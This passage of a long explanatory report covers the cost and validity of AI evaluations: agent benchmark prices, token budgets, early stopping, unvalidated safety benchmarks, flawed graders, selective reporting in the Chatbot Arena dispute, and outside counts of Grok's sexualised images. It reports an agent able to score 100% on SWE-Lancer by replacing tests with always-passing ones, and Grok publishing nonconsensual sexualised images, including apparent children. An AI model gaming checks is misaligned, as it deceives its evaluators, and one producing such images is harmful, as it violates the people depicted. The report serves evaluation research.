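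More expensive runs were often no more accurate. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of tasks right, while GPT-5 in another cost $171 and got 42%. On GAIA, an agent that cost $2,828 scored 28.5%, and one that cost $1,686 scored 57.6%. Kapoor and colleagues also found that giving models more reasoning left accuracy the same or made it worse in 21 of 36 cases. An auditor therefore can't assume that the most expensive set-up shows what a model can do, and has to pay to test several scaffolds.

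### One run is a small sample

Most of these prices are for a single run, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. SWE-bench Verified Mini, for example, has 50 tasks, and running an agent on them can cost $1,600. If the agent solves 25, the standard error of its 50% score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Its success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64% (the 95% confidence interval).

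The comparison on Online Mind2Web is also imprecise. Each run had 300 tasks, so the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 8 points if the runs are independent. The $171 agent may not be better than the $1,577 one, but the more expensive agent showed no advantage for the extra $1,406.

Repeating the runs reduces the uncertainty, but each repeat costs as much as the first. Hugging Face estimates that a credible version of HAL's tests would need eight runs per combination, which would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

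Repeated runs help less when the auditor wants to generalize beyond the tasks she tested. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half of the 50 tasks and 20% of the time on the other half. If she cares only about these 50 tasks, running each one eight times instead of once cuts her margin of error from about 11 points to about 4. If she is using them to estimate performance on a wider class of work, the margin falls only from about 14 points to 9, because repeats add no new tasks. For the same money, she could run 400 different tasks once each and reduce the margin to about 5 points. This option is more attractive when tests are cheap to write, provided that someone validates the 350 extra tasks.

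Running the same task repeatedly shows whether an agent is consistent, which adding new tasks can't. On TAU-bench, an agent's score can drop from 60% to 25% if a task only counts when the agent solves it eight times out of eight. An airline using the agent for customer service would probably care more about the 25%. By April 2026 HAL had paused its tests of new models to work on measuring reliability.

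### What a small budget hides

An auditor can also save money by capping the number of tokens an agent may use, but an agent that fails under a cap may have been able to complete the task with more tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much a model's token budget affects its results. They gave up to 12 models budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, with five attempts at each task. The models could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Models needed at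 least 30 million tokens to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The newest models gained the most from larger token budgets. AISI estimates that a leading model given 2.5 million tokens succeeds 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it has the same success rate on tasks that take 14 hours. A regulator who saw only the 2-hour estimate would badly underestimate the model.

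The two teams changed different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict HAL's finding that more reasoning often failed to help. HAL changed how long older models thought before each step, while AISI let newer models keep working, check the result and try again. In the cyber tests, the models also learned whether each answer was right. That is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack has worked, but less so for a doctor. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

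Testing at these budgets is expensive. The cyber suite has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each with 50 million tokens per attempt could use up to 17.75 billion tokens for one model. HAL used 2.5 billion across all its models and benchmarks. At $1.25 per million tokens, the price HAL recorded for GPT-5 input, the maximum would cost about $22,000, though many attempts end early. An auditor needs the large budget to show that a model can't carry out an attack, but a much smaller one may be enough to show that it can.

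### Falling prices and rising bills

Meanwhile, the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

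*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimated a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. But in the same data, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

Both trends can hold because they concern different models. The price falls for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, and it rises for whichever model has the highest score at the time. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which computation becomes ten times cheaper, but a small improvement in the top score takes a hundred times more of it. Reaching the old score then costs a tenth of what it did, while reaching the new one costs ten times what the old one used to.

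An auditor of new models pays the rising price because she has to test the model the company is selling and can't wait for a cheaper one with the same score. That model may not get much cheaper either. Gundlach and colleagues found that companies seldom change the price of a closed model after release, although Kapoor and colleagues mention that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80%.

Waiting also defeats the purpose of the audit. According to Roodman and Bye, prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% in a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. A dangerous task that a model can do for $1,000 at release might cost $340 three months later and, at that pace, about $13 after a year. An audit published a year late would describe an ability that almost anyone could already afford. Cottier makes this argument in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost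 of Intelligence* and guesses that thorough, timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

It is also unclear how far the falling prices apply to agents. Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the benchmark closest to agent work is SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. Their best estimate is that prices on it fall 4.7-fold per year, but with only 13 data points, the 90% confidence interval runs from a moderate rise to a 32-fold fall.

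Auditors do benefit from falling prices on their own tools. The model that plays the user or grades the transcript only has to be good enough, so an auditor can switch to a cheaper one each year, though she would have to check a new grader against human labels again.

### Ways to spend less

When a benchmark is a fixed set of questions, testers can often drop most of them. Hugging Face's article reports that Perlitz and colleagues cut the computation for HELM, a large benchmark suite from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. This works because a small share of the questions accounts for most of the differences between models.

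Agent benchmarks shrink much less. The best method the article cites, by Ndzomga, keeps only tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier attempts solved. It cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and roughly preserves the ranking. The saving is smaller partly because each remaining task still needs a long and variable rollout.

The method suits leaderboards better than audits, because an auditor can't learn from a ranking how often an agent leaks a customer's data. The filter also removes tasks that nearly every earlier agent failed. If a new agent solved one of those, such as a difficult break-in to a computer network, that might be the most important result of the audit.

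Another approach is to stop testing once the answer is clear. In August 2026 AISI released optstop, a free tool that does this automatically. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the method. As results come in, optstop estimates the model's success rate and a credible interval, a range that should contain the true rate with a chosen probability. It stops repeating a question, or a whole group of questions, once the interval is narrow enough (for instance, five percentage points wide) or more data no longer narrows it. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end.

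Stopping early is risky when success is rare, because a single success may be what the tester is looking for. So when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which makes the test run longer.

Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings with about 200 questions and ten repeats each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials while changing scores by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. But none of the benchmarks involved agents, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from tests with fewer questions or repeats, which describes most agent tests. An auditor who runs 50 tasks once each has no repeats to cut and ends up with an interval about 28 points wide. The intervals can also be too narrow. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Small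 savings still matter for the longest tests, because some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

Testers could also save money by sharing detailed results. A company, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because earlier testers published only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition's project Every Eval Ever offers a common format for detailed results, with converters for several popular testing programs. HAL already publishes all its transcripts. With shared results, a second group can look for new problems in existing runs or spend its money on additional ones.

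Hugging Face's article goes further and says that using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression technique combined. Its own figures don't support this for agents, because using results twice halves the cost, while Ndzomga's filter cuts it by between half and about 70%. Shared logs also don't exist on the day a model comes out. An auditor who relies on a company's logs has to trust that the company ran the test properly and published all the results, which are things an audit should check.

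### Whether cost keeps outsiders out

The EvalEval Coalition argues that cost has become a barrier to accountability because universities, government safety institutes and journalists who want to test leading agents are now limited more by money than by technical skill. One of its examples is PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Testing one agent costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for the judge model, and running six models three times each would cost more than $150,000. Gundlach and colleagues say that high costs have shifted testing towards private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only some of their data.

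These are the costs of broad comparisons, but an auditor often has a narrower question. Suppose a company says that its booking agent never charges the wrong credit card, when it does so in 5% of bookings. An outsider who runs 59 bookings has a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong charge. At HAL's average of $1.84 per rollout, the 59 bookings would cost about $109.

Supporting the company's claim is much harder. To be 95% confident that the agent makes this mistake in fewer than one booking in a thousand, an auditor needs about 3,000 bookings with no wrong charges. That costs around $5,500 at HAL's average price. It would cost $96,000 at $32 per task, the rate for the most expensive run on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

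So the coalition is right about audits that certify a new agent as safe or try to find the limits of its abilities, but it overstates the problem for outsiders looking for common faults, who can do a lot with a few hundred dollars. HAL's free software has also made their work easier. Setting up a single agent benchmark could take one person a week before HAL existed, and now it takes hours.

The coalition expects outside checks on the expensive audits to remain partial unless someone subsidises them. The companies being tested can provide some of that subsidy. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that OpenAI gave HAL's researchers free credits to evaluate its models. An auditor who relies on such credits can test only as much as the company is willing to pay for. HAL also has money from foundations and Princeton, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI alone.

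## Safety benchmark catalogues: many tests, few of them validated

Researchers have published hundreds of safety benchmarks, many of them free to download, so an auditor can run one instead of writing her own test. How much work this saves her depends on whether anyone has shown that the benchmark measures what its name suggests.

### Counting the benchmarks

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018, and many of them look neglected. Solanke rates the code repositories of 137 as stale but doesn't define the term. Only seven are labelled "popular", based on reputation and citations rather than on how many people run them. Of the 195, 165 test models only in English, so an auditor whose client serves Turkish or Hindi speakers has few to choose from.

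Benchmarks also use the same name for different measurements. Three of them report a "safety score". NESSiE's measures how reliably a model withholds information it must not reveal, CASTLE's gives equal weight to several aspects of how safe an answer is for a particular student, and MedSafetyBench's is a weighted score for medical requests. A company could truthfully advertise a safety score of 90% without its customers knowing what it had tested. Refusal rates are more confusing, because a high rate is good on SafetyPrompts, where the requests are harmful, but bad on OR-Bench, where they are harmless. Solanke gives many such examples but hasn't measured how common they are.

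New benchmark releases in Solanke's catalogue peaked at 57 in 2023, about four times as many as the year before, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. This decline suggests that cheap test-writing is not causing a surge in new benchmarks. Solanke thinks researchers may be turning from writing benchmarks to curating them.

Part of the fall may come from recent benchmarks missing from the catalogue. Solanke compiled it alone and doesn't describe the search, and recent benchmarks have had less time to attract attention. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that papers introducing language model benchmarks became more common at six leading conferences every year up to 2024. They counted benchmarks on all subjects, though, so safety benchmarks could have declined while the total grew.

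Neither count would include a test that an auditor generates and runs soon after without publishing a paper, which anyone with Bloom can do. All of Petri's seeds together would make up one entry at most. The catalogue therefore can't show whether generated tests are overwhelming the field, but it does suggest that the number of published safety benchmarks is not growing out of control.

The shortage of validation is much better documented, and it is older than Bloom and Petri.

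### What validation involves

The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers needed to show that a questionnaire measured something they couldn't observe directly, such as a personality trait. The evidence can take several forms. A test of delusional sycophancy should cover the main kinds of delusion, including persecution and grandeur (content validity). Chatbots that do badly on it should also do badly on other tests of sycophancy (convergent validity). Their scores shouldn't simply reflect another trait, such as chattiness (discriminant validity). And scores should predict what happens when people with delusions use the chatbots (predictive validity).

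Bean and colleagues looked for such evidence in 445 papers that introduced benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and filled in a questionnaire about each one. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the design captured what users want could count. About a third compared the benchmark with similar ones, and about a third with human performance. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Bloom's validation with planted quirks was better than usual by these standards.

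The percentages are approximate, because agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts also found that 31% of the benchmarks contained items written by language models, but most of the weaknesses are unrelated to automation. For example, 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. A benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam designed for students without calculators contains only numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model that does well on it may still fail with harder numbers.

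Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for known risks with predetermined triggers. They also found that 68% use single exchanges, although many harms develop over a long conversation, and that only 38% base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard. They coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

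In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result is a pass rate. Yu and colleagues show how misleading a pass rate can be by combining refusal rates for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with the frequency of each kind of request in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Multiplying the share of each kind that the model does not refuse by that kind's frequency gives a rough estimate of how often the model would answer such a request.

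| Kind of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Answered, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

(The paper prints different results for the last two rows, but they don't follow from its own formula and inputs.)

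The model refuses a slightly higher share of sexual requests than violent ones, but it would answer about six times as many sexual requests because users make them far more often. This estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's, which may be wrong. It also leaves out severity, and eleven bad answers about self-harm could easily matter more than 9,000 pieces of erotica. Of the 210 benchmarks, 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those include a principled reason for their cutoffs.

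Automation can help with some of this. Yu and colleagues want more open-ended searches for unexpected failures and cite the model-written tests of Perez and colleagues as a good example. Petri runs the same kind of search.

### Benchmarks without users

Benchmark developers often don't learn whether anyone relies on their work. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but "didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. They mentioned the cost, the difficulty of getting new data and seeing no sign that an update would matter to anyone.

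The exception was a developer who gives each dataset an estimated expiry date. He assumes that AI companies will soon train on any prompt he publishes, so he treats writing new ones as a recurring expense, and cheap test-writing would help him.

The developers who worked in industry didn't use published benchmarks to check their own products. They relied on internal tests, attacks by their own testers, user logs and complaints, all of which they could update continually. Outsiders rarely see these tests. Five people, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the field, but their accounts are consistent with the stale repositories Solanke found. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body such as NIST could collect reports of which benchmarks people use and pass them on to the developers.

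An auditor who picks a benchmark from a catalogue may therefore be its first serious user in years. She would have to check whether models have been trained on its questions, whether the software still runs and whether the grader works.

### The agent that did nothing

A broken grader can produce ordinary scores. The original version of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that HAL uses, includes airline customers who ask for things the rules forbid, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse. The grading software compares the airline's database before and after, and passes the agent if nothing has changed.

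In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks because those tasks were impossible by design and an empty reply counted as a pass. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could look up flights and change bookings, passed 35%.

A score of 38% would not look suspicious, since a mediocre agent might well get it. The flaw also distorts comparisons between agents that do work. Suppose one agent handles 60% of the legitimate requests but gives in to half of the forbidden ones. It scores 0.6 × 62 + 0.5 × 38, or about 56%. Another handles only 30% of the legitimate requests but passes all the forbidden ones, because it does nothing whenever a customer becomes difficult. It scores 0.3 × 62 + 38, or about 57%. From these nearly equal scores, an airline couldn't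 tell that the first agent serves twice as many customers or that the second never breaks the rules.

Safety benchmarks are especially prone to this error because a model can avoid doing harm by doing nothing. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on any test that only counts harmful answers. NESSiE avoids this problem by pairing each piece of information the model must withhold with one it should provide. Its joint score counts a success only when the model gets both right, so a chatbot that always refuses scores zero.

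Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the agent if and only if it completed the task. The checklist breaks these conditions down into practical steps, such as keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, clearing leftover data between tasks and including a program that proves each task can be solved. It also covers reporting, including whether the developers give margins of error and compare agents with a trivial baseline.

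The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven broke the first condition, seven broke the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work. The test files were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace each test with one that always passes, without needing the password. In the web-browser section of OSWorld, by contrast, one agent's score was 28 percentage points too low because 13 of 46 tasks had broken when real websites changed.

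Most of these benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, and the researchers chose them partly because leading AI companies use them. If faults this large can persist in tests with many expert users, an obscure safety benchmark with a repository that is no longer updated probably has faults too.

### How much checking models can do

The faults in τ-bench and SWE-Lancer would have been cheap to find. An agent that returns nothing makes no model calls, so running it on a whole benchmark costs almost nothing. An auditor can also try an agent that lists every possible answer, or have a coding model look for ways to reach the test files. Benchmarks are also cheap to write, but checks for mechanical faults like these can probably keep up if someone bothers to run them.

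Wrong or ambiguous questions are harder to detect. In the experiment from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Gemini 3.0 Flash found at best two thirds of the recorded faults in 50 biology questions. Suppose that people write 1,000 questions, 10% of them faulty, and that for the same money a model writes 20,000 with the same fault rate. If a checker that matches Gemini's best result removes two thirds of the model's 2,000 faulty questions, about 670 remain among 18,670, or 3.6%. The model-written benchmark then has a lower fault rate than the human one, even though it contains more faulty questions (670 compared with 100).

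The calculation favours the checker because it ignores false alarms, which a person would have to sort out, and uses the best result from a small experiment. The remaining faults are also the ones that models tend to miss. If the models being tested misread an ambiguous question in the same way as the checker, the fault may never be found.

Models can also repair graders. In October 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, replaced the rules behind its score for how reliably agents use the command line with a judge model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the old rules had counted some successful commands as failures and missed some real errors. The judge model considers what each command was for. Arena also changed the scoring formula. Many models moved up or down the ranking. The announcement gives no figure for how often the judge agrees with people, so users have to take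 the improvement partly on trust.

Cheap automated checking helps least in deciding whether a test measures the right thing. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed had organised repeated training sessions and rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. A model can't settle such a disagreement by rereading the answers. Yu and colleagues had a related problem with their trial benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems. Their judge model gave the same rating as an expert on 77% of 30 answers. In most of the disagreements, the expert had noticed something the teenager implied but didn't say, which is the skill one would most want in a judge of conversations about suicide.

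### Choosing which results to publish

Even a sound test sometimes produces a wrong result. The more tests a company runs, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly favor its model, and the company can choose to publish only the flattering results. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of making an unsafe model look good. With ten independent tests, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty, it is about 64%. Readers would put little weight on a single pass if they knew the model had failed the other nine tests, but they can't know this if the company publishes only the pass.

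People can also skew results by running one test repeatedly and publishing only the run that suits them. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, the score of an agent with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of 7 points. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, so a company that publishes its best run would report about 61%, and a critic who publishes the worst would report about 39%. Few people can afford repeated runs of the most expensive agent benchmarks, but anyone can afford to repeat short automated conversations.

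A sceptic who reruns the benchmark can expose the trick, because the agent's score will probably fall back towards 50%. But a rerun doesn't help when the company has chosen among different tests. It could generate ten sets of scenarios about delusions and publish only the set on which its chatbot does best. That set might give the same high score every time, because its scenarios happen to suit the chatbot. The sceptic would have to write her own scenarios, or the company would have to commit to a test before seeing any results. An auditor with confidential access could also ask for the records of every test the company ran.

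### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

A public dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by general quality rather than safety. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns millions of these votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

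Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies were testing many private versions of their models on Arena's leaderboard and could disclose only their best score. Meta had 27 private versions just before it released Llama 4. Google had ten, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Around the same time, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that it had customized its public Llama 4 entry to appeal to human voters.

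Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed. Larger companies tested more versions because they built more of them.

The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing ten versions raised the score by about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing twenty raised it by about 50. Arena objected that these gains depend on how much the versions differ in quality, which the researchers had assumed. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

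Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was noise. But a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score roughly 20 points too high on average. This is much closer to Arena's estimate than to 100 points, but it would still put the model ahead of several rivals until new votes corrected its score.

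Meta's versions presumably differed, and new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Arena considers such selection useful because a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. But this selects the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best one for a hospital that wants accurate answers.

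Private testing also gives companies data, because they see the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that this result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard itself, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model instead of human voters.

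One disagreement was mostly about labels. Arena accused Singh and colleagues of putting the share of open models at 8.8% when it was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Their own total is 38.6% when models with downloadable weights are included.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Judging by its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena has partly adopted the five reforms they proposed.

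| Proposed reform | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted. Arena gives private results only to the company |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. The only limit is Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | Not adopted |
| Show under-tested models to voters more often | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions, and the scores correct for unequal exposure |
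| List all retired models | Adopted |

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in if the company tested the model privately before release. This deals with lucky scores but doesn't tell readers how many other versions the company tried.

In September 2025, Arena began selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. By June 2026, these sales were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Some of the companies that would have to accept stricter rules on private testing are now Arena's customers.

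## The count of Grok's sexualised images: an audit without the company's consent

An auditor who uses Petri or a benchmark has to invent a situation and see how a model responds. In the winter of 2025–26, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted its answers publicly on Musk's social network X, so outsiders could instead count what it had already done.

In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit any posted photograph with one click. Many users asked Grok to undress the women and children in other people's pictures, and Grok published the results. On 22 January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies and campaigns against online hate, published *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). CCDH estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000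 that appeared to show children.

### From 20,000 images to three million

CCDH wanted to describe the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted to X from 29 December through 8 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 and used an AI tool to identify photorealistic, sexualised images of people. An image counted if it showed someone in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. For images of children, software helped to find candidates, and researchers reviewed them to confirm that the person was clearly under 18.

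The tool flagged 12,995 images, and 101 images passed the check for children. The rest is multiplication:

- 12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.00 million sexualised images
- 101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

(The total of 4.62 million follows from CCDH's unrounded results, 3,002,712 and 23,338.)

The first estimate has little sampling error. With a sample of 20,000 images, the margin of error on the 65% share is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images, each representing 231. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. But Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This treats the middle of the range as its minimum and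 applies a legal label to a category that CCDH defined more broadly.

The AI tool's mistakes could change the first estimate much more than chance could. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that the tool flags). If both are 95%, the false alarms and misses cancel out and the count is right. But the F1 score would also be 95% if the tool caught every sexualised image and about 10% of its flags were wrong, in which case the true share of sexualised images would be 59%. The score would be the same if the tool raised no false alarms and missed about 10% of the sexualised images, and the true share would then be 72%. The F1 score therefore fits any count from 2.7 to 3.3 million images.

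Even 2.7 million would support CCDH's conclusion. The tool's errors matter little here because the behaviour was so common. But sexualised images of children made up only 0.5% of the sample, so false alarms could easily have outnumbered real cases, as with the chatbot that seldom reinforced delusions. The human check removed false alarms but couldn't recover images the software had missed. CCDH also took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, so the count may leave out some of the worst images.

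The estimate depends most on the assumption that the sample was random. If the collection method favoured posts that attracted a lot of attention, harmless images might have been only half as likely as sexualised ones to enter the sample. The true share would then be 65 / (65 + 2 × 35), or 48%, and the total would be 2.2 million. A sample ten times larger, collected the same way, would have the same error. If X had removed sexualised images before anyone collected them, that would bias the estimate downward.

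### Two other counts

Two other groups analysed Grok's images around the same time. AI Forensics, a small nonprofit, did so in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). The New York Times published its own estimate on the same day as CCDH, in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
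| Dates of the images | 25 December–1 January | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised, photorealistic images of people |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |

The results are closer than they look. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire. The Times counted only women and got 41%, which it considered conservative. It also got a total similar to CCDH's from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. That total was more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, a period two days shorter than CCDH's. A badly skewed sample is still possible, but three groups would have had to make similar mistakes.

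The counts of children agree less well. Bouchaud checked by hand the images of people who looked 18 or younger and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of the same size. The dates and definitions differ, but the gap is threefold, so "thousands or tens of thousands" is a safer estimate than 23,000.

CCDH's figure of three million counts sexualised images, including ones of people in swimwear, and some people appear in many of them. It therefore doesn't show how many people Grok undressed against their will. CCDH did not capture the prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether the people pictured had consented or whether the originals already showed them in bikinis. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and could read what users asked for. Nearly all were replies to other posts,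 and in 97.5% of those replies the person asking was not the author of the original post. This suggests that consent was often missing, although the figure covers all requests, only about a quarter of which were for images.

### Why outsiders could do this, and what they couldn't see

These counts were possible because Grok's images were public on X, where researchers could collect them in bulk or buy data from a company that had already done so. Most chatbots answer in private, so an outsider cannot count, for example, the images ChatGPT generated last week.

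Even a small charity could have paid someone to sort 20,000 images by hand, which would take about 56 hours at ten seconds per image. Cheap classification mainly saved time, and it spared people from looking at thousands of abusive pictures. Bouchaud collected the images on 2 January, classified them with one of Google's small Gemini models and checked 100 by hand. AI Forensics published the report three days later. The time saved is greater for the Times's 525,000 images, which would have taken one person about 36 working weeks at the same rate.

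The count also describes actual use, because Grok was answering real users. There is therefore no question of whether the scenarios were realistic or whether the model detected a test.

But the count leaves out requests that Grok refused, so the 65% would be the same even if Grok had refused nine requests in ten. Analysing the images also could not show what safeguards the company had or how many people worked on safety. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

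The largest gap in the count was Grok's own website and app, where users generate images in private. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that by 13–14 January the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, while the website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures. Another count of public posts at that point would have made it look as if X had nearly solved the problem.

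Outsiders could check the private versions only by making requests themselves. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters did this and found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when told that the people shown had not consented. A few such requests can show that a safeguard fails, but not how many people are exploiting the failure.

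### What happened before and after the count

The public outcry was well under way when CCDH published its estimate. Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and use of the feature soared. X restricted it to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in the week before the count came out, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Conger and colleagues report that authorities in India, Malaysia and the United States had also begun inquiries. CCDH's estimate came too late to have caused any of these steps, though AI Forensics' earlier report may have contributed.

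The count gave people a sense of the scale. The US House Judiciary Committee included the Times article with both estimates in its documents for a hearing on 4 February. CCDH also followed up its own sample and found that 29 of the 101 images of children were still on X on 15 January.

X and xAI did not respond when the Times asked for comment. The week before, X had said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* notes that Musk had put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

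By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. It narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints after X changed the age checks that had let some unverified users see pornography. The European Commission was also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. That case was still pending on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Outside counts are most useful for checking such self-assessments, because a regulator can compare the company's rating with evidence the company did not produce.

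### Sued for collecting posts

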